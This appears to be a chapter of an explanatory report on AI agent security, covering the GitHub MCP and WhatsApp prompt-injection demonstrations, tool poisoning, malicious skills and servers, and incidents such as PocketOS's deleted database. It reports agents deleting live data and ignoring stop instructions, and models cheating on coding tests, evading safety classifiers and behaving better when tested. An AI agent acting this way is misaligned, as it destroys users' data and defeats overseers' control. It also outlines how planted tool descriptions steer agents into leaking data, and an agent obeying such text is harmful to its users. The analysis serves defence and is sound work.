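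A similar way to leak data was discovered in another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, in May 2026. Willison reports that Cowork could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. Although the user was the only recipient, opening one of these messages could load an outside image and leak data through the image request.

### The GitHub MCP server

GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories, and its MCP server lets an agent work on them. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how a stranger could use a public repository to get data out of private ones.

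The GitHub MCP server works through the user's account, so it can also reach the user's private repositories, as heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. Anyone with a GitHub account can introduce outside text by filing an issue, such as a bug report or request, on a public repository. Invariant Labs set up a demonstration account with a public Pacman game and several private repositories, then filed an issue on the game that asked for information about its author. Acting as the owner, the researchers told Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

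The agent read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request included the name of a private project and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

The owner was fictional, so the demonstration harmed nobody. In *The Dark Side of “Just Hooking Up” AI Agents to GitHub*, Maple reported knowing of no active attacks of this kind at the time.

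No part of the system had malfunctioned. The server correctly read issues, opened private repositories and proposed changes, all of which a coding agent may need to do. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone. Claude Desktop asked the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says that many users choose "always allow". DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* points out that approval protects only users who check the details every time, which becomes tiring when an agent makes many calls.

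Invariant Labs recommended limiting agents to the repositories they need and allowing only one repository per session. The second rule would stop an agent that had read the public issues from opening a private repository in the same session. It would also block legitimate jobs that involve two repositories. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but the reasoning does not depend on that software.

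GitHub has since made several changes. In August 2025, it announced that the server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets, and block any call that contained one (GitHub, 2025). GitHub acknowledged that other data could still leak. The scan would probably not have caught the leak in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad is not the kind of secret it looks for.

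In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server now removes invisible text from issues and pull requests by default. This would not have helped either, because the issue in the demonstration was visible. The same release added an optional lockdown mode for public repositories, which withholds content written by anyone who lacks permission to change the code. That would have kept the issue from reaching the agent. But public projects rely on bug reports from strangers, and DevClass had called an earlier proposal for such a filter crude because it would hide many useful contributions.

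GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* describes a 2026 confused-deputy flaw in lockdown mode itself, on servers shared by several users. The mode ran its access checks with the credentials of whoever had connected first, even when the request came from someone else.

In July 2026 the security company Noma found the same pattern in another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, a stranger could open an issue that made an agent with access to several repositories copy private material into a public comment. Noma called this GitLost.

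The lack of known victims is typical. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of AI security incidents for the latest edition of its top ten risks, which ranked prompt injection first and moved excessive agency from sixth to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop injections, so that few clear successes reach public databases. That may be right, but the record would look the same if attackers had seldom tried. Victims may also fail to notice, since an employee hit by EchoLeak would have seen little more than a broken image.

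### Why permissions grow too broad

Developers often connect an agent through a person's existing account because that is the quickest way to make it useful. People usually have far more access than they use. The software vendor Curity cites a 2026 analysis of more than 3 billion permissions, which found that only 4% had been active in the previous 90 days. Nearly a third of all the permissions let someone change or delete sensitive data.

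Some of the unused permissions may be for rare jobs, such as closing the annual accounts. An employee with no reason to use them may never do so, but planted text can lead an agent to use them. Financiarul gives the hypothetical example of an agent that compares suppliers' offers, one of which contains an instruction to collect the company's existing contracts for a compatibility check. The agent can comply if it works through the account of a buyer with access to the whole contract archive, but not if it can open only the offers.

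Services also tend to offer permissions in large bundles. Permission to read email often covers the entire mailbox, including password resets, even when the task needs only one message from an airline. Before the December 2025 release, a user of GitHub's server who wanted two particular tools had to load two groups containing 27 tools in total. GitHub now lets users pick individual tools, though it promoted this mainly as a way to save space in the model's input.

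Access also tends to last longer than the task. Finding a flight number takes a minute, but the mailbox token may remain valid for months. Just-in-time access instead grants a permission when a task needs it and withdraws it afterwards. O'Reilly reports that in a January 2026 CyberArk survey of 500 US security practitioners, only 1% had fully adopted this approach for powerful accounts. In a Delinea survey, 74% of organisations said that AI agents and other automated accounts needed permanent access to keep systems running. Both companies sell access-management software, so they benefit from drawing attention to the problem. But the organisations have a practical reason for permanent access, because an agent that works overnight may stop if its access expires and nobody is awake to renew it.

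Finally, people usually approve connections one at a time. One person may let an agent read the contract archive because it needs the contracts, and someone else may later let it send email. Each decision can be reasonable even though the two permissions together create a way to leak the contracts. MCP makes such combinations more common because users can mix tools from different suppliers, and no supplier controls the whole set. An employee who connects ten services makes ten decisions, but those services form 45 pairs. As with Tymshare's compiler, the danger can arise long after the original program was finished. An assistant that has safely summarised contracts for a year can start leaking them once someone connects it to email.

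## What risks come with tools, skills and extensions written by others?

Few deployers write every part of an agent themselves. They connect it to third-party tools, install ready-made instructions for common jobs, or run it in a browser that already contains other people's extensions. Any of these can be malware, and can also add text that the model reads.

### How outside parts reach the model

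The harness passes tool definitions to the model, including those from MCP servers, and whoever runs a server writes its tools' descriptions. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, points out that the model reads these descriptions as trusted context before it writes the arguments for a call. A description may legitimately tell the model to look up an order number before issuing a refund, but the model also follows harmful instructions because it trusts the description that contains them.

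Some servers are packages that run on the user's computer, under the user's identity and with access to the user's files. Others run on remote machines, where the user cannot inspect their code.

A skill is a set of written instructions for a type of job, sometimes packaged with scripts. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) gathered 31,132 skills from marketplaces in December 2025 and found only 3,574 scripts among them, so most skills seem to have been text alone. When an agent loads a skill, the text enters the model's input, and the agent carries it out with the user's permissions. The security company Noma considers skills harder to monitor than MCP tools, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). A log can record a tool call's input and output, but for a skill it shows only that the agent loaded the text, so tying a later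 deletion to a particular line of the skill is guesswork.

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a browser, and many can read and change the pages a user visits. When an agent works in the same browser, an extension can alter the text the agent reads or try to send the agent commands.

Reviewers who look only for malicious code will miss harmful text. In June 2026, the security company AIR tested this with a skill for designing web pages. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the skill's file and found no malicious code. The skill sent agents for setup instructions to an outside web page that AIR controlled and changed after the review. Hoppe notes that every instruction would have been good practice in an honest skill. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the test gave the company control of more than 26,000 agents, but this is AIR's own count, and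 AIR sells protection against such skills.

### Tool poisoning and the WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool's description. This form of indirect prompt injection does not depend on the agent opening a particular email, because the description is in the model's input whenever the tool is connected, whatever the user asks for. Many programs show only the tool's name or a short summary, so the user may never see the instructions.

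A poisoned description can also change how an agent uses another provider's tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to a trusted email server and to a second server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained false information about how to send email. When the user asked the agent to email someone, it sent the message to the researchers instead.

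Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an attacker could change a tool's description after the user had approved it. The agent had access to the user's WhatsApp account through a trusted server. A second server offered a random fact of the day, and its description was harmless when the user approved it. The next time that server started, it supplied a new description with instructions about WhatsApp messages, and nothing alerted the user to the change. When the agent next sent a message, it included the chat history and addressed the message to the researchers.

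The agent never had to call the fact tool. Isolating the second server's code would not have helped, because the server only supplied a description. Cursor asked the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and only the start of the text. A user in a hurry could easily have approved it.

Invariant Labs then tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing planted text. The agent leaked the user's contacts, but the attack took the researchers more work. They suggest that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, perhaps because of training such as the instruction hierarchy. If that is right, an attacker who can write a tool description has an advantage over one who can only send a message.

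These were single demonstrations from spring 2025, with no success rates reported, and current models might well refuse the same text. The March 2025 version of the MCP standard, which Glama (2025) reproduces, already included a warning that developers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That advice is of limited use when a server changes its description after the user has come to trust it.

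### How common are malicious components?

Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 for its report *Plug and Pray*. The components came from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages, and from collections of MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the results does not give the number of components Ox flagged as suspicious or the criteria Ox used. The percentages in the summary are easy to misread without those details, and they do not all have the same denominator.

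| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers with prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged MCP servers |
| MCP servers that run code on installation or import | 16% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Skills with prompt injection or tool poisoning | 26% | Flagged skills |
| Skills that run code on installation or import | 0% | Flagged skills |
| Skills that direct agents to send data out | 44% | Apparently flagged skills |
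| MCP servers with an identifiable source owner | 70% | Flagged servers or all servers; unclear |
| MCP servers on infrastructure the publisher controls | 67% | Flagged servers or all servers; unclear |
| Malicious in the first version Ox observed | 82% | Presumably malicious MCP servers |

The 22% is therefore the share of flagged servers that contained such instructions, not the chance that a given MCP server is poisoned. If Ox had flagged one server in a hundred, only about one in 450 would have contained them. The 82% can hardly refer to all MCP servers, since that would make four in five of them malicious. The 67% is the share of servers whose running code outsiders cannot verify, but it is unclear whether that means all MCP servers or only the suspicious ones.

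Ox sells a security platform that covers MCP servers, so it benefits if companies conclude that their existing tools scan for the wrong thing. Companies still need to scan for bad code, because the 0% for skills covers only code that runs automatically on installation or import, and a skill can also contain a script for the agent to run later. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and found that most were ordinary software supply-chain abuse in a new format, much of it from a few large campaigns.

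Academic studies give a better idea of how many skills are malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or 0.16%. A single actor accounted for more than half of the activity. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills and flagged 620. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 400, or about 0.27% of the total. Both figures are probably too low, because scanners can miss malicious skills.

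Marketplaces' own scanners flag far more skills than have been confirmed as malicious. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that 46.8% of skills were flagged as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Since confirmed rates are well below 1%, most of these flags are more likely to be false alarms than undiscovered attacks.

There is less evidence on MCP servers. In July 2026, Padilla tested 414 live servers on the public internet and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. They include ordinary software flaws, such as SQL injection, and a flaw in prompt templates that lets an attacker override the model's instructions. These are weaknesses an outsider could exploit, so they do not show how many operators meant harm.

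### Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic extension that lets Claude read and act on web pages, using the accounts its user has already signed in to. In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that other extensions could send commands to Claude for Chrome, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. Claude for Chrome accepted any command from Anthropic's own site, claude.ai, without checking which program on the page had sent it.

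In May, Anthropic restricted this route to nine built-in tasks. The security company Manifold Security reported in July that another extension could still start those tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that Anthropic had limited which requests could be made this way but not who could make them. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar, The Hacker News (2026) reports. According to TechRadar, the Gmail task looks for promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links.

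The attacker needs a rogue extension that is already in the user's browser and can run code on claude.ai. By default, Claude for Chrome still asks the user to approve the task before it reads anything. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 with the approval step and 9.6 without it.

Manifold had reported the problem to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying issue under ClaudeBleed, which it said was not yet completely fixed. Manifold also reported that the extension's side panel could start with its approval checks turned off. Anthropic classed this as informational, saying that only the extension could start the panel that way. The Hacker News agrees that outsiders could not directly use this weakness, but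 warns that another bug could expose it.

The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July and confirmed that both weaknesses were still there. As of 14 July, Anthropic had not issued a patch or publicly responded to Manifold's findings.

The attacker does not write any text for the model. Anthropic wrote the prompt, and it arrives by the normal route, so Manifold's classification of the attack as indirect prompt injection is a stretch. The extension is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, and the model cannot detect that its user did not start the task. Manifold reproduced the flaw with the Opus, Sonnet and Fable models. Even a model that resisted every planted instruction would still carry out the task, so the extension has to be fixed to verify that a person made the request. Manifold says one more line of code would do this. In the meantime, Malwarebytes advises users to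 turn off "Act without asking" and review their other extensions.

### Pinning, signatures, review and renewed approval

A harness can pin the version a user approved by recording its digital fingerprint and rejecting anything that does not match. Invariant Labs recommended this for servers and tool descriptions, and it would have stopped the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration. It would also have protected people who had pinned an early version of postmark-mcp, the first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use. The server's first fifteen versions were clean, and the next contained a line of code that stole data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). Noma notes that skills are usually static files, whereas an MCP server set to "latest" can fetch new code every time the agent loads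 it.

Pinning cannot make a bad first version safe, and by Ox's count most malicious servers were malicious from the start. With a remote server, the user can pin the description but not the code behind it. Pinning AIR's web-design skill would not have frozen the outside page agents were directed to read. The harness also has to enforce the pin, and in September 2026 AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin without verifying that they had received it. Users also have to update pinned versions eventually to get security fixes.

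A publisher's signature can show which account or build process a component came from, which makes it harder to impersonate a known company, but it does not show that the component is safe. VentureBeat describes a 2026 incident in which 84 malicious packages carried valid records of origin because they had come from the correct repository through its usual publishing process. AIR says it gained control of 925 existing skills by taking over the repositories behind them. Banning a publisher may not achieve much either. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found malicious skills reappearing under new names and authors.

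**Review of descriptions.** Invariant Labs wants programs to show users the text that the model receives. This would expose a crude attack, but few users will read long descriptions for every tool, and AIR's skill looked harmless to people who did read it. Marketplaces could do more of the reviewing. Ox Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. Marketplace checks don't guarantee safety, though. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that claimed to have security measures. Reviewers also need to look at what a running server sends, which Padilla warns can differ substantially from its registry entry. Reporting does work once someone has found a malicious skill. Platforms removed all 157 that *Do Not Mention This to the User* had confirmed.

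**Renewed approval.** A harness could ask the user to approve a tool again whenever its description changes. In March 2026, *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol, noted that current MCP clients did not even alert users to such changes. An alert would have given the user in the WhatsApp demonstration a chance to disconnect the fact tool, if it showed the new text and alerts were not so frequent that users dismissed them without reading.

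A tool can also become dangerous without any change to its description. Ox tested Claude Code with Haiku 3.5, an old and fairly weak model, and a malicious server that first requested a harmless file. The user chose "always allow". The server then requested a type of file that often holds passwords and keys, and received it without another prompt. Anthropic responded that "always allow" is documented to work this way and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. A newer model might have refused the second request, but the user's approval already covered it.

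## Why do agents do damage when nobody attacks them?

An agent can destroy data during an ordinary job, even when its input contains no planted text and no malicious component is installed. Engineers often call this overeager action, meaning that the agent takes a step its user never asked for, usually because the step looks like a way to finish the task.

The loop that makes agents useful also makes it possible for them to do damage without an attacker. When a tool call fails, the model can explain the problem and stop, or it can make another call. Developers usually want it to keep trying, since an agent that gave up at every missing file wouldn't be much use. But the next call may be a workaround that nobody would have approved, and the harness will run it if the agent's permissions allow.

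### PocketOS: a workaround with a borrowed token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live production database, which its customers relied on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

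The agent, which was built into the Cursor editor and ran Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found the Railway token it needed in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single deletion request, and the volume turned out to contain the production data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

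Railway's own description of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to everything in the account. It also confirms that Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, whereas a deletion through Railway's website could have been undone for 48 hours.

Crane wrote that Railway stored the volume's backups inside the volume, so they disappeared too, and PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. The company spent that Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that PocketOS recovered its data two days later, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got all of it back.

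Some reports differ on the credential. Tom Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, deleted the database, and then looked for the backups. His article centers on an interview with the head of AppViewX, a company that sells software for managing such keys. Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token and a single request. Their version is much more likely to be right, because they agree on these details even though they were publicly blaming each other at the time.

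The agent's reason for the deletion is less clear. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation fits the events but may not be true, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* recommends some caution about details that come from the chatbot itself.

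The agent also listed the safety rules it had broken. The rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a Git command. An engineer would see that the rule's purpose covered it, but the model had to infer that because the rule didn't state it.

Crane says every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. However, Abdelwahab mentions no limit on what a token can do within its project or environment, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live data.

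### Live files behind a folder link

Unlike the PocketOS agent, which had no reason to delete anything, an agent in a September 2026 case was supposed to delete some files but misjudged which ones were disposable. The account comes from a developer's Reddit post, since deleted, and nobody has confirmed it independently.

The developer had asked Claude Code for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the instructions were to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

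TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that the project's script could not refresh the existing mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to clear it. The mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which look like normal Windows folders but lead to a folder elsewhere on the computer, in this case to the live project.

As a safeguard, the agent's script avoided symbolic links, but Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that Windows junctions are a different kind of pointer. The script followed the junctions into the live project and kept deleting. In 103 seconds it removed 55,550 files, 48,218 of them live. That is about 540 files a second, so a person watching the screen could not have saved much.

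The script also deleted the folders where Git stored the project's history. Git could still list 7,221 file paths but could not restore their contents. The developer admitted to not using GitHub properly; doing so might have preserved a copy elsewhere. The agent discovered the damage itself and told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

The instruction to leave the originals alone did little to protect them, because the agent's script treated everything it reached through the mirror as part of the mirror. The damage was possible because the agent had write access to the live project, although a job that works on copies only needs to read the originals.

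Two other users have reported similar accidents. In August 2026, Sebastien Guillemot was using Claude to write a script that would tidy up after other agents. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Claude tested whether the script would recognise the home directory as dangerous to delete. The script passed, but the test's cleanup step used the same variable name as the test itself, so it deleted the home directory. Guillemot recovered most of the data from other records. Anthropic's harness had earlier switched the job from Claude Fable to the weaker Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware suggests that Fable might have caught the error, but nobody has tested this.

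The other accident involved OpenAI's Codex. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports losing about 240 GB, mostly from a downloads folder outside the project. The user had earlier moved that folder to another drive and redirected the usual location to it. Redirected folders are common on Windows, and the path alone may not show where the files are stored.

### Credentials the agent was not looking for

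A misplaced credential gave the PocketOS agent the power to delete. An agent can also expose credentials just by reading them, because whatever it reads usually goes to a provider's servers.

In November 2026, the security company NordLayer described a case it had found with its monitoring product, AI Scout. According to TechRadar's *I leaked secrets*, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file, which also contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file and so sent everything in it to an outside AI service. It did this in ten sessions over three weeks.

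At one point the assistant was working on a fresh copy of the project, which lacked the file. It then retrieved all the computer's environment variables, where programs keep settings and often passwords, and this exposed more credentials. The assistant recognised what it had done and recommended replacing the exposed credentials.

These claims about an unnamed company come from NordLayer, which sells the product that detected the leak. The word "leak" may also overstate what happened, because the passwords went to an AI service the engineer was already using, and NordLayer does not report any misuse. But another company now had the passwords in its records, so replacing them was sensible.

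The assistant mostly did as it was told. Its instructions sent it to a file that contained one token it needed and several it did not, and nothing stopped it from reading them all. It repeated the mistake because a new session does not normally include the conversation from the last one. Unless the harness stores a note or somebody changes the project's instructions, the assistant starts again with the same directions and file.

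Harnesses can also save credentials in files that people later publish. Claude Code asks before running a command, and if the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file inside the project. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 of these files on GitHub. These files exposed 2,539 secrets across 1,994 repositories, or about 2% of the repositories with such a file.

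To keep the file out of Git, Claude Code adds it to a list of ignored files on the developer's computer. That list is not copied with the project, so the protection fails on another machine. In 539 repositories, Claude had co-authored the change that affected the file. Most of the owners were individual developers, but Apiiro also counted 63 organisations.

The AppViewX executive gave Smith another example, again without naming the company. An agent was asked to create a sample database for testing. It found a key to a remote server, copied real customer data from it and put the data where the whole team could see it. Nobody had told the agent to anonymise the data or make it up. The person who asked thought "sample" was clear enough, but the agent also had access to real customer data.

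### Instructions to stop

People often try to prevent such accidents by writing rules into the agent's instructions. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, even though he had told it to change nothing.

In late February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her Gmail account. TechRadar reports that she had first tried it on a small test inbox, where it worked as intended. In her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails, and it continued after she told it to stop.

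Yue said she had told the agent to ask before acting, but the real inbox was so large that the harness had to compress the conversation, as Codex does with long ones, and her instruction was lost. This would explain why the problem did not appear with the test inbox, which was too small to trigger compression, but not why the agent ignored her later messages.

A restriction can also fail in the harness. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged this and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed it to a bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. In that mode, the harness should have blocked the commands whatever the model produced.

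Written rules still help, and some models follow them much better than others. In one of Anthropic's tests, summarized by All Things How, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both tried to cheat 45% of the time when given coding tasks they could not complete honestly. When the instructions told them not to cheat, the rate fell to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7. Even the lower rate is still high if the forbidden action is deleting a database.

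### What Anthropic's system cards report

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report of test results, for Claude Mythos Preview. One section covers destructive or reckless actions that models take while pursuing a user's goals. In one test, models worked on simulated production systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of that section, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

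Opus 4.6 was the model used at PocketOS. Anthropic built the test to bring out this behaviour, so the 8.2% does not mean that Opus 4.6 would wreck one production system in twelve. The comparison between models is more useful because they faced the same test. The thirtyfold drop from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview must therefore come largely from the models.

The results in the later cards are more mixed. Anthropic reported a substantial drop in reckless and destructive actions from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but wrote that Mythos 5 still sometimes acts destructively to achieve a user's goal. When researchers examined the model's internal activity during such actions, they found signs that it represented the actions as transgressions. If so, some of these failures do not come from misunderstanding what is allowed, and explaining the rules more clearly would not prevent them.

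Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes occasional attempts by the model to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain improper access to a service. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. They were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal. Anthropic gives the same 0.01% upper limit for Mythos 5.1, released in September.

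A completion is one response from the model, and a long job can involve hundreds. Suppose the rate were exactly 0.01% and each completion carried an independent risk. A job with 200 completions would then have about a 2% chance of including at least one attempt:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 0.02

The true figure is probably lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and attempts are likely to cluster in a few difficult jobs. The figure also counts attempts to get around restrictions, whether or not they worked or did any damage, so it might not include an agent that deleted the wrong folder with valid permissions. Neither this figure nor the 0.8% measures how often customers' agents destroy something.

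The tests can't settle the question either, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. According to All Things How, Opus 4.7 showed more signs of this on the destructive-action test than earlier models did.

### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest collection of such accidents comes from the data security company Cyera. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, safety research, the security press and developers' online discussions. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean, filter and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system had harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved.

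Their breakdown adds up to more than 188:

| Type of incident | Cases |
|---|---|
| Poor access controls, bypassed guardrails or extra privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Disrupted services or vehicles | 30 |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records | 23 |
| Financial losses | 19 |
| **Total** | **218** |

Some cases may belong to more than one group, but Halamish and Tokarev do not say so. Their definition is also broad enough to include a chatbot whose customer records were in a publicly accessible database, which is an ordinary configuration error, not an agent's action. Several other cases are complaints that users filed on GitHub about Claude Code. According to one, a user told it to close a cryptocurrency position, and it moved nearly all of the user's available balance to another account. Such complaints may be accurate, but they give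 only the user's account of what happened. For PocketOS, Halamish and Tokarev write that some data was permanently lost, which contradicts Railway's account.

Even a more careful selection would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many jobs agents carried out in those organisations. The 188 cases would be one in about 53,000 if there were ten million jobs, but one in more than five million if there were a billion.

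The count of 188 is incomplete. Halamish and Tokarev expect that companies rarely disclose leaked secrets or excessive permissions, and may not notice them. Public cases tend to be dramatic, since a developer who restores a deleted folder from last night's backup has little reason to post about it. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days.

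For the same reasons, the trend is hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents in businesses. More use would produce more accidents even if agents were becoming safer, and press interest may also have grown. The collection does show that these accidents happen in many organisations and with agents from several companies, and that deletion is the most common kind reported.

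### Is it the model's fault?

Many engineers think the blame in these stories is misplaced. On Reddit, the consensus about the 48,218 files was that the developer had ignored basic practice by keeping no remote copy, and the developer partly agreed. In December 2025, tamnd posted a similar story, *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. One commenter was unsurprised, pointing out that Claude Code's option to skip permission prompts has "dangerously" in its name.

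Some people also blamed PocketOS, at least in part, for its loss. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked on Railway's forum what Railway would change, and one reply was that customers should be fine if they did not leave a production key in a random file. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision knowingly, because PocketOS thought the token was only for domains. Still, PocketOS had left a live credential where an agent could read it, and a careless employee or an intruder could have used it too.

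The formula for expected harm in the section on permissions helps separate these explanations. The model affects p(a), the probability of a harmful action. Credentials and file permissions determine which actions are possible, and backups reduce L(a), the loss when a harmful action happens. Some engineers blame careless access or missing backups. These explain why the agent could reach the files and why the files could not be recovered, but not why an agent that was supposed to fix a credential mismatch deleted a volume, or why Opus 4.5 failed Anthropic's test much more often than Mythos Preview did.

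Backups also don't help with leaks. Even if the company in NordLayer's case had backed up all its data, its passwords would still have gone to an outside service.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a system that customers used to track their cloud spending when it deleted and recreated the environment, causing a 13-hour outage, the Financial Times reported. Amazon called this user error. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro make changes without a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required for changes by human engineers.

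Bonner (2026), in *AI Agents in Production*, considers that claim defensible only in a narrow sense. He argues that if a company gives agents an engineer's access without the checks that apply to engineers, the difference between user error and agent error is "largely academic". Bonner works for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, but Amazon's internal notes support him. In them, Amazon described a pattern of incidents linked to AI-assisted changes and acknowledged that best practices were not yet fully established, which makes it hard to blame the incidents on careless engineers.

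Bonner also describes an accident at Meta in March 2026. An engineer asked an internal agent for help with a technical problem. Someone acted on the agent's advice, and for about two hours employees could see sensitive data they were not authorised to view. Meta said that a human colleague could have given the same bad advice. The person who followed the advice exposed the data using their own access, so narrowing the agent's permissions would not have prevented the exposure.

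## Why do providers' usage policies not prevent these failures?

Providers' contracts make the customer responsible for what an agent does and forbid many harmful uses. But providers wrote most of these rules with people who intend harm in mind. An agent can leak someone's salary or delete a database even when its owner has broken no rules.

### What the policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including developers who use its API and end users of other companies' products built on Claude. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Among other things, the policy bans breaking into computer systems without the owner's authorisation, writing malware, committing fraud and gathering private data without permission.

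Only a short passage of the policy deals with agents in general. Agents must follow the same policy as everything else, and users are responsible for ensuring this, including when an agent acts through tools, browsers or connected systems. Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of forbidden uses, such as spamming emergency services, manipulating online polls and getting into another person's account with their stored credentials. In every example, the customer is using the agent to do the harm. Anthropic gave similar reasons for the new rules on cyberattacks it announced in August 2025, saying that agents could be used for large-scale abuse, malware and hacking.

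OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from destroying or breaching someone else's system or property, and from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as credit, employment and critical infrastructure without human review. The policies mention neither agents nor prompt injection. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises the latest changes, which concern the training of rival models, children, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that pass on access to OpenAI's models.

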